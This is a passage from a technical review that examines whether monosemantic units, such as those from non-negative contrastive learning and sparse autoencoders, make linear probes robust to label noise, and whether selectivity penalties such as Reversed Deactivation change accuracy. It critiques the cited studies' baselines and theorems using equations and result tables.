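These gains are as large as those for the probes, but fine-tuning is a poor choice at such noise rates. A probe on the ordinary frozen network scores 48.9% at 80% noise and 34.5% at 90%, higher than the non-negative fine-tuned network. With labels this noisy, freezing the pretrained weights would help more than making the units more monosemantic.

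### Is monosemanticity the cause?

NCL and the SAE both raise semantic consistency, but most units stay mixed even on ImageNet-100. Scores are lower on CIFAR-100, at 8.2% for NCL and 3.1% for the SAE. Zhang and colleagues are therefore comparing very mixed units with somewhat less mixed ones.

The gain tends to be larger when the consistency score is higher. At 90% noise, the lowest score (3.1%) comes with the smallest gain (2.6 points), and the highest score (12.3%, for NCL on ImageNet-100) comes with the largest (13.6 points). The middle two are in reverse order, with a gain of 11.2 points at a score of 7.2% and 9.6 points at 8.2%. The number of active latents can't explain this pattern by itself, because the SAE keeps 256 of them on both datasets but gains four times as much on ImageNet-100. However, these are only four results from two methods and two datasets, which also differ in other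 ways.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a more direct link between monosemanticity and accuracy in the probes trained with 90% label noise. For the class with the highest accuracy, boathouses, the unit with the largest weight responded most strongly to images of boathouses. For the class with the lowest accuracy, jeans, the unit with the largest weight responded to images from several classes. They also computed the semantic consistency of the most active unit for each image. On ImageNet-100, the average was 22.5% for correctly classified images and at least six percentage points lower for misclassified ones.

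But this could be because some images are easier to classify. An image of a typical boathouse probably activates a consistent unit and is also easy to classify, so the same correlation might appear with clean labels.

There is also a more general reason to doubt that single meanings matter to a linear probe. Suppose the probe starts with all its weights at zero and learns by ordinary gradient descent, with or without a penalty on the squared weights. Each step adds multiples of the training images' representations to the weights, so at any point in training the scores for a new image $x$ are

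$$Wf(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\left(f(x_i)^{\top}f(x)\right)$$

plus an offset for each class. Each $a_i$ is a list with one number per class, and it depends only on the errors that the probe has made so far. Those errors depend on earlier scores, so the whole calculation uses the representation only through inner products between images. As in the fur-and-wheels example, a rotation leaves every inner product unchanged.

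We could therefore apply a random rotation to NCL's outputs, which would mix the meanings of all the units and remove nearly all the zeros. The probe would still make exactly the same predictions at every noise rate, even though the units with the largest weights would now have mixed meanings.

This argument doesn't hold for optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately, such as Adam, or for a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, because both treat the units individually. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the optimiser or the penalty for their probes. But if they used plain gradient descent, which is common for linear probes, neither single meanings nor sparsity can directly cause the gains. NCL and the SAE must then help by changing how the images are arranged relative to each other, for instance by making the classes more compact.

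Monosemantic units and a good arrangement could still tend to occur together. In the ideal case that Wang and colleagues analyse in their NCL paper, each image belongs to one hidden class and activates only that class's unit. A probe then only has to learn the most common label in each hidden class, and 50 correct labels easily outnumber the four or five for any wrong class. But in this ideal case, ordinary contrastive learning has the same solutions up to rotation, so a probe on its features would be just as robust. The gains in real networks must come from something this theory leaves out, such as imperfect training.

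### Missing comparisons

Testing features that are as sparse as NCL's but more mixed in meaning could separate the effect of sparsity from that of single meanings. Wang and colleagues tried to make ordinary contrastive features sparse by penalising their absolute size. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%, while NCL raised it to 88.6%. But only 0.03% of the penalised entries became zero, compared with about 70% under NCL, so the comparison did not match sparsity. It also used clean labels, so it did not test learning from wrong ones.

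Cui and colleagues trained a network with more than twice NCL's consistency on ImageNet-100. If consistency protects a probe from wrong labels, their network should be far more robust to them than NCL. They compared the two only on clean labels, so it would also be useful to compare them on wrong labels.

Ordinary features might also catch up if the probe were better regularised, meaning that something kept it from fitting its training labels too closely. Three details suggest that Zhang and colleagues' probes had room for improvement:

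- On CIFAR-100, NCL's accuracy rises from 52.8% to 54.2% when 10% of the labels become wrong. Worse labels shouldn't help a well-tuned probe. The wrong labels may have acted as a crude regulariser, in which case NCL's loss of 1.8 points on clean labels may also be partly due to the probe.
- Every probe trained for 50 passes. Classifiers trained by gradient descent on noisy labels tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise the wrong labels later, so a representation that a probe fits more slowly can look more robust at a fixed stopping point. Stopping each probe at its own best moment would remove this advantage.
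- The probes probably used the outputs of SimCLR's projector, a small network that sits on top of the main one during pretraining and that researchers usually discard afterwards. Its 2,048 outputs match the SAE's inputs, while ResNet-18 itself ends in 512 units. Wang and colleagues got 66.8% on ImageNet-100 from an ordinary network's projector, exactly the figure in the table above, and 68.7% from the layer usually used. That layer would also give the probe a quarter as many weights with which to memorise wrong labels.

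A very simple classifier shows what regularisation could achieve. Average the representations of all the training images labelled $c$, and call the result $m_c$. If $\mu_c$ is the true average for class $c$, $\bar\mu$ is the average over all classes, and the classes are equally large, then symmetric noise gives

$$m_c-\bar\mu=\left(1-\frac{\eta C}{C-1}\right)(\mu_c-\bar\mu)$$

apart from sampling error. At 90% noise, every class average moves ten elevenths of the way towards the overall average but stays in the same direction from it. A classifier that compares an image with these directions would therefore lose accuracy only through sampling error, whether its units are monosemantic or not. How large that error is depends on how spread out each class is, so compact classes would still help. Zhang and colleagues compare representations but not ways of training the probe, so their results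 don't show how much of the gap better training would close.

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) compares linear probes that use three common kinds of weight penalty with a mixture of experts, a system that sends each input to a few of its specialised parts. The inputs were activations from the small language model T5, with random noise added. The mixture lost less accuracy in most settings, particularly when the noise was strong. This suggests that sparse, specialised probes can have an advantage that a weight penalty doesn't reproduce. But the labels were correct, and an expert that handles one group of inputs isn't the same as a unit with one meaning.

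### Testing SAEs on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help because a probe should need fewer examples if a latent already represents the concept it has to find. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They fed the texts to the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations in its twentieth layer at the last token, the final piece of text the model reads.

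Each SAE probe was trained on the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, with $k$ set to 16 or 128. The probe was a logistic regression, the usual linear classifier for two classes, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes it to use few of these latents. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents in total.

The competition was five standard methods trained directly on the activations:

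- logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation
- a nearest-neighbour classifier
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

The researchers tried ten settings for each method and scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

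The main comparison, called the "quiver of arrows", tests whether someone who picks the method with the best AUC on validation examples does better on new data when SAE probes are among the options. This guards against trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, varying the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets.

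To test label noise, the researchers flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels. The quiver doesn't work here because the validation labels are wrong too, so they compared a single SAE probe, with 128 latents, with logistic regression on the activations. The SAE probe did better on some datasets, but it was no better on average at any noise rate and seemed to do worse as the noise increased. They also found no advantage for SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B under scarce data, class imbalance or label noise.

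Kantamneni and colleagues found one case where a single latent was more robust to real labelling errors. The dataset CoLA labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where its output conflicted with the labels, such as "He will can go", were mislabelled. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. On those sentences, a classifier that used only this latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than the 128-latent probe, which in turn did much better than logistic regression on the activations.

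However, all three classifiers were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the single-latent classifier must have done worse on the sentences that were labelled correctly in the first place. It is also extremely simple, with little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the latent's meaning or the classifier's simplicity protected it from the wrong labels.

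### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of noise is not the main difference. When labels are binary, flipping a fraction $\rho$ of them multiplies the difference between the class averages by $1-2\rho$. By this measure, 90% noise among 100 classes is about as severe as flipping 45% of binary labels, which is within the range Kantamneni and colleagues tested.

Their baselines were stronger, though, because they chose the penalty for logistic regression from ten values, while Zhang and colleagues report no such tuning. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per layer, so the baseline had more than three weights for every training example, about as many as the CIFAR-100 probes. It had as much capacity to overfit as those probes but still performed about as well as the SAE.

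Another result from Kantamneni and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. On 60 of the datasets, they built SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. These probes beat a baseline that used only the last token on 19.6% of the datasets. When they also gave the baseline the whole text, and chose between the last-token and whole-text versions of both methods, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

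The probes also used the SAEs differently. Kantamneni and colleagues selected individual latents and penalised the absolute size of the weights, so it mattered which concept each latent represented. This makes their experiment a more direct test of whether single-meaning units help. But a probe with 128 latents loses any information in the thousands of others, and their probes generally improved as they added latents. Zhang and colleagues' probe used all 2,048 latents, so it did not lose information this way.

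The SAEs were also trained differently. Kantamneni and colleagues used existing SAEs trained on general text, and these may have no latent for a particular question. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the outputs of a network that had learned from the same image collection as the probe, so the latents were more likely to suit the 100 classes.

Kantamneni and colleagues' results count against the idea that SAE latents generally protect a probe from wrong labels, but they have little bearing on NCL, which changes the network itself and gave the largest gains on images. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the image probes with the penalty and stopping point tuned for each representation. If NCL still did best, randomly rotating its outputs would show whether the probe benefits from what the individual units mean.

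## Why might mixed features be more fragile under noise?

Zhang and colleagues think that mixed units make it easier for a classifier to overfit to noise. They support this with a small artificial model in which they chose the concepts themselves, and with a theorem about an even smaller model. The artificial model reproduces the pattern they found in images, but the theorem doesn't explain that pattern.

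### Forty concepts in twenty dimensions

Each input is a list of 40 numbers, one per concept. A concept is absent (0) with probability 0.2, and otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The label is the strongest concept, so there are 40 classes. The network compresses the 40 numbers into 20 dimensions and expands them back to 40, giving $h=W^{\top}Wx$, where $W$ has 20 rows and 40 columns.

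Zhang and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct its input and obtained two kinds of solution. In one, $W^{\top}W$ is diagonal with 20 nonzero entries, which means that the network keeps 20 concepts separate and drops the rest. In the other, the network stores more than 20 concepts in overlapping directions. They then trained a linear probe on each representation and measured its accuracy:

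| Test | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels and inputs | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Clean training, Gaussian noise on test inputs | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The separate units can't score much above 0.50 on clean data because half the time the strongest concept is one of the 20 that the network dropped, and the probe can only guess. The mixed units score higher because they keep some information about more concepts.

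Wrong labels reverse the ranking of the two representations, probably because the probes overfit. With 40 classes, the correct label stays the most common one at any noise rate below 97.5%. A probe with enough training data should therefore still score close to 0.50 on the separate units when 90% of labels are wrong, but the actual probe scored 0.31. The score fell even more on the mixed units, although both representations have 20 independent dimensions and so allow equally flexible probes. A plausible explanation is that interference reduces the margin by which the strongest concept beats its rivals, so the same random error in the probe's weights changes more answers.

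Noise in the test inputs works differently from label noise, because the probe has learned from correct labels. When the network drops a concept, it also drops the noise in that concept, while mixed units carry noise from more concepts into the same 20 dimensions.

The model is a hard case for mixed units because superposition works best when concepts are rare, and each input contains 32 of the 40 on average. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of training examples, the strength of the input noise or any repeated runs for this experiment, and the instructions for their published code cover only the image experiments. These omissions make it hard to judge how reliable the gaps of 5 and 3 percentage points are.

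### A theorem about two concepts

The theorem reduces the model to two concepts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one unit. Each concept is again zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The label $y$ is 1 if $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. Ties occur only when both concepts are zero, and they count as class 0. The separate unit is $x_1$ and the mixed unit is $x_1-x_2$.

To compare them, Zhang and colleagues use the score

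$$J=\frac{\Delta\mu}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the distance between the unit's average values for the two classes, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations within each class. A high score is supposed to mean that a linear classifier can easily separate the classes. With clean labels, the mixed unit scores 10.2 and the separate unit 6.2.

Flipping labels turns each class into a blend. At a noise rate of 25%, about 76% of the examples labelled 0 really belong to class 0, and about 73% of those labelled 1 really belong to class 1. This brings the two averages closer together, by the same factor for both units. It also increases the variance within each labelled class. If a fraction $w$ of the examples with some label come from class 0 and the rest from class 1, the variance becomes

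$$\tilde\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_0^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_1^2+w(1-w)\,\Delta\mu^2$$

According to the theorem, noise reduces $J$ by a larger proportion for the mixed unit, and the separate unit has the higher $J$ at noise rates of 25% and above. The noise-free figures in the table below come from the paper. We calculated the others after correcting an error in two of the blending weights in its appendix, where $1+S^2$ should be $1-S^2$ ($S$ is the probability that a concept is absent).

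| | Separate, clean | Mixed, clean | Separate, 25% noise | Mixed, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta\mu$ | 0.406 | 0.748 | 0.203 | 0.373 |
| $\sigma_0$ | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.304 | 0.419 |
| $\sigma_1$ | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.317 | 0.426 |
| $J$ | 6.20 | 10.16 | 2.10 | 2.09 |

The order does flip under the corrected formula, at a noise rate of about 24%, but the gap stays small. At 40% noise, the separate unit scores 0.77 and the mixed one scores 0.72.

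### Does the score measure robustness?

The flip depends on how each unit's output is scaled. If we multiply a unit's output by 2, $\Delta\mu$ doubles but $\sigma_0\sigma_1$ quadruples, so $J$ halves. A linear classifier can cancel the change by halving its weight on that unit, so its predictions need not change. If we divided the mixed unit's output by $\sqrt2$, so that its weights had length 1 like those of the separate unit, its score at 25% noise would rise from 2.09 to 2.96, and it would score higher than the separate unit at every noise rate below one half.

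The variance formula also shows that the mixed unit's score in the theorem falls faster because the unit separates the classes better. The last term grows with the square of the distance between the classes, so mixing up their labels adds more variance to a unit that separates them well. At 25% noise, this term adds about 0.10 to the variance within each labelled class for the mixed unit and about 0.03 for the separate one.

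Zhang and colleagues say that they borrow the idea from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating classes. Its usual criterion, the Fisher ratio, doesn't depend on scale:

$$F=\frac{\Delta\mu^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}$$

By our calculation, the mixed unit has a Fisher ratio of 3.80 on clean labels, compared with 1.25 for the separate unit. At 25% label noise, the ratios fall to 0.39 and 0.21. The mixed unit's ratio is at least 1.7 times the separate unit's at every noise rate below 50%.

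We can also calculate accuracy directly. For the mixed unit, the rule "answer 1 if $x_1-x_2$ is above zero" gets every label right. For the separate unit, the best rule is to answer 1 if $x_1$ is above 0.375, because $x_2$ is then more likely than not to be smaller than $x_1$. This rule is right 77% of the time. Symmetric noise below one half doesn't change either rule, because it moves every probability closer to one half but never across it. So with unlimited data, the mixed unit would still be right 100% of the time and the separate unit 77%.

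The separate unit has no advantage here even when data is scarce. Suppose a classifier learns which class has the higher average from 20 examples, ten with each label, with 25% label noise. Under a normal approximation, it gets the direction wrong about 7% of the time with the separate unit and about 2% with the mixed one. Both classifiers learn only one weight and an offset, which leaves little room for overfitting.

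The mixed unit also has an unfair advantage, because $x_1-x_2$ is exactly the quantity that determines the label. If the label instead depended on whether $x_1$ is above one half, the separate unit would always be right, while the best threshold on the mixed unit would be right only 78% of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar debate in neuroscience about neurons that respond to several things. Orhan and Ma (2015) found that mixing two stimuli makes each harder to recover in their model, but suggested that mixing may suit tasks that depend on a combination of the two.

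A companion theorem covers noise in the inputs. If each concept receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda$, the variance rises by $\lambda^2$ for the separate unit and by $2\lambda^2$ for the mixed unit, which collects noise from both concepts. The separate unit has the higher $J$ once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.55. But by our calculation, the thresholds from clean data are still right about 67% of the time for the mixed unit and 63% for the separate one at that noise level, so this theorem doesn't explain the result of the 40-concept experiment either.

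### Overfitting with many units

If symmetric label noise doesn't change the best rule, any benefit from separate units must come from helping a classifier find that rule with limited data. The theorem can't show such a benefit because it covers only one unit. A probe with thousands of weights can fit many accidental patterns in wrong labels, and sparse or separate units might reduce the harm in at least two ways.

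One is that the right answer may depend on only a few units. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, analyse a two-class problem with $d$ inputs, of which only $s$ matter. A logistic function of those inputs gives the probability of each label, and the actual label is a random draw. With $n$ examples, where $n$ is larger than $d$, they prove bounds on the excess risk, meaning how far a classifier's expected loss is above the lowest possible:

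$$\text{ordinary gradient descent: at least of order }\frac{d-1}{n},\qquad \text{a method that favours few inputs: at most of order }\frac{s\log d}{n}$$

With 2,048 inputs, of which ten matter, the numerators are 2,047 and about 76. The theory doesn't specify the constants, so the actual advantage may not be 27-fold, but it grows with the number of irrelevant inputs. The randomness of the labels causes the whole gap. A learner given the exact probabilities could recover the right weights without favouring solutions that use few inputs.

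Ordinary gradient descent does badly here because rotating the inputs doesn't change its predictions. It therefore can't prefer a rule that uses ten inputs to one that uses a little of all 2,048. Ghosh and colleagues' alternative replaces each weight $w_i$ with a product $u_iv_i$ and trains the two factors. If they start out equal, the weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-2w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

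where $L$ is the loss. Weights that are already large change faster, while those that start near zero and receive no consistent push stay there. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) studied the same trick for predicting a number in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. They found that training first passes very close to the right weights and only later fits the noise, so stopping at the right time gives a good result. Ordinary gradient descent learns the signal and the noise at the same rate.

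Monosemantic units could help in this way if each class depends on few of them and the probe's training favours using few. Standard training methods don't favour this. Plain gradient descent favours neither few units nor many, and Warmuth and colleagues found that Adam, a popular optimiser, tends to learn the noise before the signal when few inputs matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE probes with a penalty that favours using few latents, but on average these did no better than ordinary probes when labels were wrong.

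The other possibility, which doesn't require a special probe, is that errors spread through overlapping representations. A memorised wrong label affects another image's scores in proportion to the inner product of the two images' representations, so it has no effect if they share no active units. Ordinary contrastive outputs are almost all nonzero, so a wrong label can slightly affect unrelated images, and thousands of such errors can add up. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' idea that better separation limits overfitting, but the separation here is between images rather than concepts, and a rotation that gave every unit several meanings would preserve it.

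### Evidence from the image probes

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of latents that their SAE keeps active on ImageNet-100, out of 2,048. This is the closest they come to changing the dose:

| Active latents | Clean labels | 30% noise | 60% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| 128 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
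| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| No SAE | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

Sparser latents reduce accuracy when the labels are clean and raise it by up to 11 points when 90% of them are wrong. We would expect this from a regulariser, which discards some useful detail along with the accidental patterns. At 30% noise the two effects roughly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues report semantic consistency only for the version with 256 active latents, so we can't tell whether the sparser versions were also more monosemantic.

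Shi and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in an experiment by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into sparser ones without adding connections. The neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, but splitting them at random produced nearly the same improvement. Sparser wiring may therefore have mattered more than how concepts were grouped within neurons.

The choice of layer has an even larger effect than the SAE. Zhang and colleagues' main results use the projector's output. A probe on ResNet-18's own final layer, which is smaller, has fewer weights with which to memorise wrong labels, but it overfits far more. With an ordinary contrastive network, this probe is more accurate on clean labels than one on the projector's output (68.6% compared with 66.8%), but its accuracy falls to 49.3% at 30% noise and 9.7% at 90%. The probe on the projector's output still reaches 34.4%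 at 90% noise.

NCL has almost no advantage below the projector, scoring 9.8% at 90% noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that NCL doesn't force those units to be monosemantic, so this result fits their account. But much of the gain at the projector doesn't require training for monosemantic units. The ordinary projector gains 25 points over the layer below it without such training, and NCL's projector adds another 14. The ordinary projector probably improves because contrastive training teaches it to ignore differences between altered copies of an image, leaving the probe less image-specific detail to memorise.

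Zhang and colleagues also tried symmetric cross-entropy, a loss function designed to resist wrong labels, at 95% noise. It improved accuracy, and combining it with monosemantic representations improved accuracy further. This is some evidence that the representations do more than make up for a poor choice of loss, although the experiment tested only one alternative loss and didn't tune how long each probe trained.

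### Do accurate predictions rely on consistent units?

Zhang and colleagues compared the most active units in probes trained with 90% label noise and found similar results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, the units' average semantic consistency was 14.9% for correctly classified images and 9.4% for misclassified ones. They conclude that classifiers that do well under noise tend to rely on monosemantic units.

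However, the comparison is between images within one classifier, not between robust and fragile classifiers. Images that activate consistent units may simply be easier to classify. The prediction also depends on the probe's weights, so the most active unit may not be the one that determines it.

A more informative comparison would follow the same images as the noise increases. If consistent units protect against wrong labels, accuracy should fall less between clean and noisy training on images that activate them than on equally easy images that don't. Deleting the consistent units and retraining the probe would test whether its accuracy depends on them. Zhang and colleagues report neither test, so their result shows that consistent units and correct predictions occur together, but not that one causes the other.

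## Does making units less monosemantic improve accuracy?

Two studies have reported higher accuracy after pushing networks away from monosemantic units, which should lower accuracy if those units are generally useful. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos reported that one image classifier gained two percentage points when its units became less class-selective. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to inhibit monosemantic neurons and reported smaller gains in language, image and weather models. But the first gain has not appeared in other networks, and most of the later gains are about as large as a mild regulariser might give.

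### Turning selectivity up and down

Earlier researchers mostly studied selective units by ablation, which means setting a trained unit's output to zero. Leavitt and Morcos point out that this only shows how a network copes with losing a unit it has learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. They therefore changed the training loss to

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

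The first term is the usual cross-entropy between the correct labels $y_c$ and the predictions $\hat y_c$. In the second, $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers don't count more. A negative $\alpha$ lowers selectivity and a positive one raises it. The average excludes the output layer, because its units have to be selective for classes.

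Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting. Two of the architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, learned CIFAR-10. The third, ResNet18, learned Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering selectivity had these effects:

| Network | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
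| ResNet20 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

ResNet18's accuracy improved at every strength from $\alpha=-0.1$ to $\alpha=-2.5$, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular setting. The other two networks didn't improve, but they could lose most of their selectivity with little drop in accuracy.

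Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha=5$. Some units in ResNet20 had stopped responding to any image, but a variant of ReLU that prevents this did not restore accuracy. Accuracy also fell without units becoming sparse. At $\alpha=0.7$, ResNet20 had lost 5 points of accuracy while most of its units still responded to over 80% of images. These networks are therefore very different from NCL's, whose units don't respond to most images, so we can infer little about NCL from these results.

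### Did selectivity fall or just move?

A network could lower the penalty without changing much by rotating its representation, as in the fur-and-wheels example. Each unit would then mix several classes, but a later layer could still recover the original directions. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of units in one network that match linear combinations in another. The resulting distance is zero if one representation is a rotation, or any other reversible linear transformation, of the other. Networks that differ only in their random seeds still end up a little different, so the researchers used the distance between them as a baseline. If the penalty only rotated the representation, the distance between penalised and ordinary networks should match this baseline. The distance was larger than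 the baseline at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

That rules out a pure rotation, but it doesn't show that the difference lies in selectivity. For the second check, the researchers searched each layer for the rotation that made its units most class-selective. This maximum selectivity fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the network had lost selectivity in every direction. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so any selectivity that individual units lost there may have moved into other directions.

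The network can also reduce the penalty by raising a unit's baseline activity, which lowers its index. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1 for its favourite class and 0.2 for the rest, so its index is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If its activation rises by 1 on every image, the index falls to 0.8/3.2, or 0.25, but the unit distinguishes the classes just as well as before, and a later layer can subtract the extra 1. Both checks also cover this case, because canonical correlation analysis ignores constant shifts and the search for the best rotation first subtracts each unit's minimum. The fall in selectivity therefore seems to be real, but some of the drop from 0.35 to 0.22 could still come from higher baselines.

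### Early layers and early training

The effect depends on the layer. When Leavitt and Morcos lowered selectivity only in the first three layers, they reproduced much of ResNet18's accuracy gain. Lowering it only in the last three layers made ResNet20 less accurate and improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, a gain that disappeared when they lowered selectivity slightly more.

This makes it harder to read the result as evidence against monosemantic units. Early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, which appear in images of every class. Like the "fur" unit, a unit for vertical edges has a single meaning but low class selectivity. Rewarding low class selectivity may therefore preserve such units or even encourage them, while rewarding high class selectivity pushes them to respond to classes instead of edges. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita, which found that networks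 generalised better when their units were more selective for edge orientation, and that removing the most orientation-selective units did more damage than removing others.

The effect of penalizing class selectivity also depends on when the penalty is applied. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied a larger network, ResNet-50, on the full ImageNet dataset. They found that class selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and falls back over the next few. They then penalized selectivity in these layers very strongly ($\alpha=-20$). Accuracy was lower throughout training if the penalty was on from the start, but hardly fell if it began after one epoch or later. When the penalty was on for only the first few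 epochs, the network needed more than 20 further epochs to recover.

Their explanation is tentative. Early in training, the representations in the first and last layers are very similar, which suggests that the network is still almost linear. Later layers may then rely on crude class detectors in earlier ones until the network has learned something better. Making those detectors even more selective during the first four epochs also reduced accuracy, so the network seems to develop roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself.

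Ranadive and colleagues report no gain from lowering selectivity, even with a mild penalty of $\alpha=-1$, the setting that worked best for ResNet18. The two-point improvement therefore comes from only one combination of network and dataset. Tiny ImageNet had about 450 training images per class, compared with 4,500 for CIFAR-10 and roughly 1,300 for ImageNet. The gain appeared only where data were scarcest, as we would expect if the penalty worked mainly by reducing overfitting. Leavitt and Morcos don't compare the penalty with another regulariser, such as stronger weight decay, so we can't tell from their results whether it did.

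These results concern clean images. Leavitt and Morcos later found that lower selectivity helps with corrupted images and higher selectivity with adversarial attacks.

### Reversed Deactivation

Wang and colleagues started from the hypothesis that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They compare these neurons to a pupil's memorised answers, which are useful when the pupil can't yet work out a solution but get in the way of more general skills. As evidence, they switched off a French neuron in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. But a larger model might have more French neurons, in which case losing one would matter less even if each was monosemantic.

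If the hypothesis is right, training a model to have fewer monosemantic neurons should improve it at any size. For each input, Wang and colleagues find the neuron with the highest Monosemantic Scale, which is the one whose activation is furthest from its usual value relative to how much it normally varies. They replace its activation $z$ with its past mean $\bar z$ before passing it on. The later layers then have to use other neurons to get that information.

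Making the neuron itself respond less is harder. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 but outputs 7 for a picture of a cat. If the 7 is replaced with the mean, the later layers receive 1 and make a worse prediction, which produces a gradient that would push the value up. If this gradient reaches the neuron unchanged, its output rises from 7 to, say, 8, and the neuron becomes even more of a cat detector. If the replacement value is a constant, no gradient reaches the neuron and its output stays at 7.

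Reversed Deactivation flips the sign of the gradient, so the same request lowers the output to 6. All three methods fit one formula:

$$z'=-\Delta z+\left[\bar z+\Delta z\right]_{\text{fixed}}$$

Training treats the part in brackets as a constant. The value of $z'$ is always $\bar z$, but its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\Delta$. Setting $\Delta$ to 0 makes $z'$ a constant, setting it to −1 passes the gradient through unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Reversed Deactivation. The researchers prove that a small enough update with a positive $\Delta$ moves the neuron towards its mean if the loss grows as the replacement value moves away from the original one. This condition amounts to assuming that the neuron's original output was the right one.

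### Is it the monosemanticity?

Wang and colleagues tested the three methods while fine-tuning pretrained models. The language model BERT took GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Three sizes of Swin, an image classifier, took ImageNet. A smaller network predicted rainfall in Hong Kong from radar images, where a lower error is better. The "tuned" column shows Reversed Deactivation after a search over the number of neurons to inhibit and the size of $\Delta$:

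| | Original | Constant | Gradient unchanged | Reversed | Reversed, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin, small (28M) | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin, medium (50M) | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Swin, large (88M) | 85.1 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Rainfall, absolute error | 1003.41 | 1003.56 | 1003.40 | 1003.25 | 998.81 |
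| Fall in Monosemantic Scale per update | 0.003% | −0.017% | −0.044% | 0.013% | not reported |

The last row comes from the largest Swin model. After one update, the researchers fed in the same input again and measured how much the neuron's score had changed. Reversed Deactivation lowered the score by 0.013% and ordinary training lowered it by 0.003%, while the other two methods raised it. The changes are tiny because the learning rate was very low, but they go in the directions the theory predicts.

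Accuracy doesn't change in step with the monosemanticity scores. On the largest Swin model, passing the gradient through unchanged raised the score and Reversed Deactivation lowered it, yet both ended at 85.1% accuracy, the same as the original. On the medium model, all three methods gained 0.2 points. All three hide a neuron's most unusual activation from the later layers, much as dropout hides random ones. Any shared gain must come from this or from the extra fine-tuning, since only one of the methods makes neurons less monosemantic.

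Reversed Deactivation's strongest result is on GLUE, where it beat the other methods by at least 0.4 points. Most of that lead comes from CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, where it scored 54.5 and the unchanged gradient scored 51.8. Without CoLA, by our calculation, the two methods average 83.4 and 83.3, and the original averages 83.0. The original's scores also come from the paper that introduced BERT rather than from a new fine-tuning run, so differences in setup or luck may account for part of the gain.

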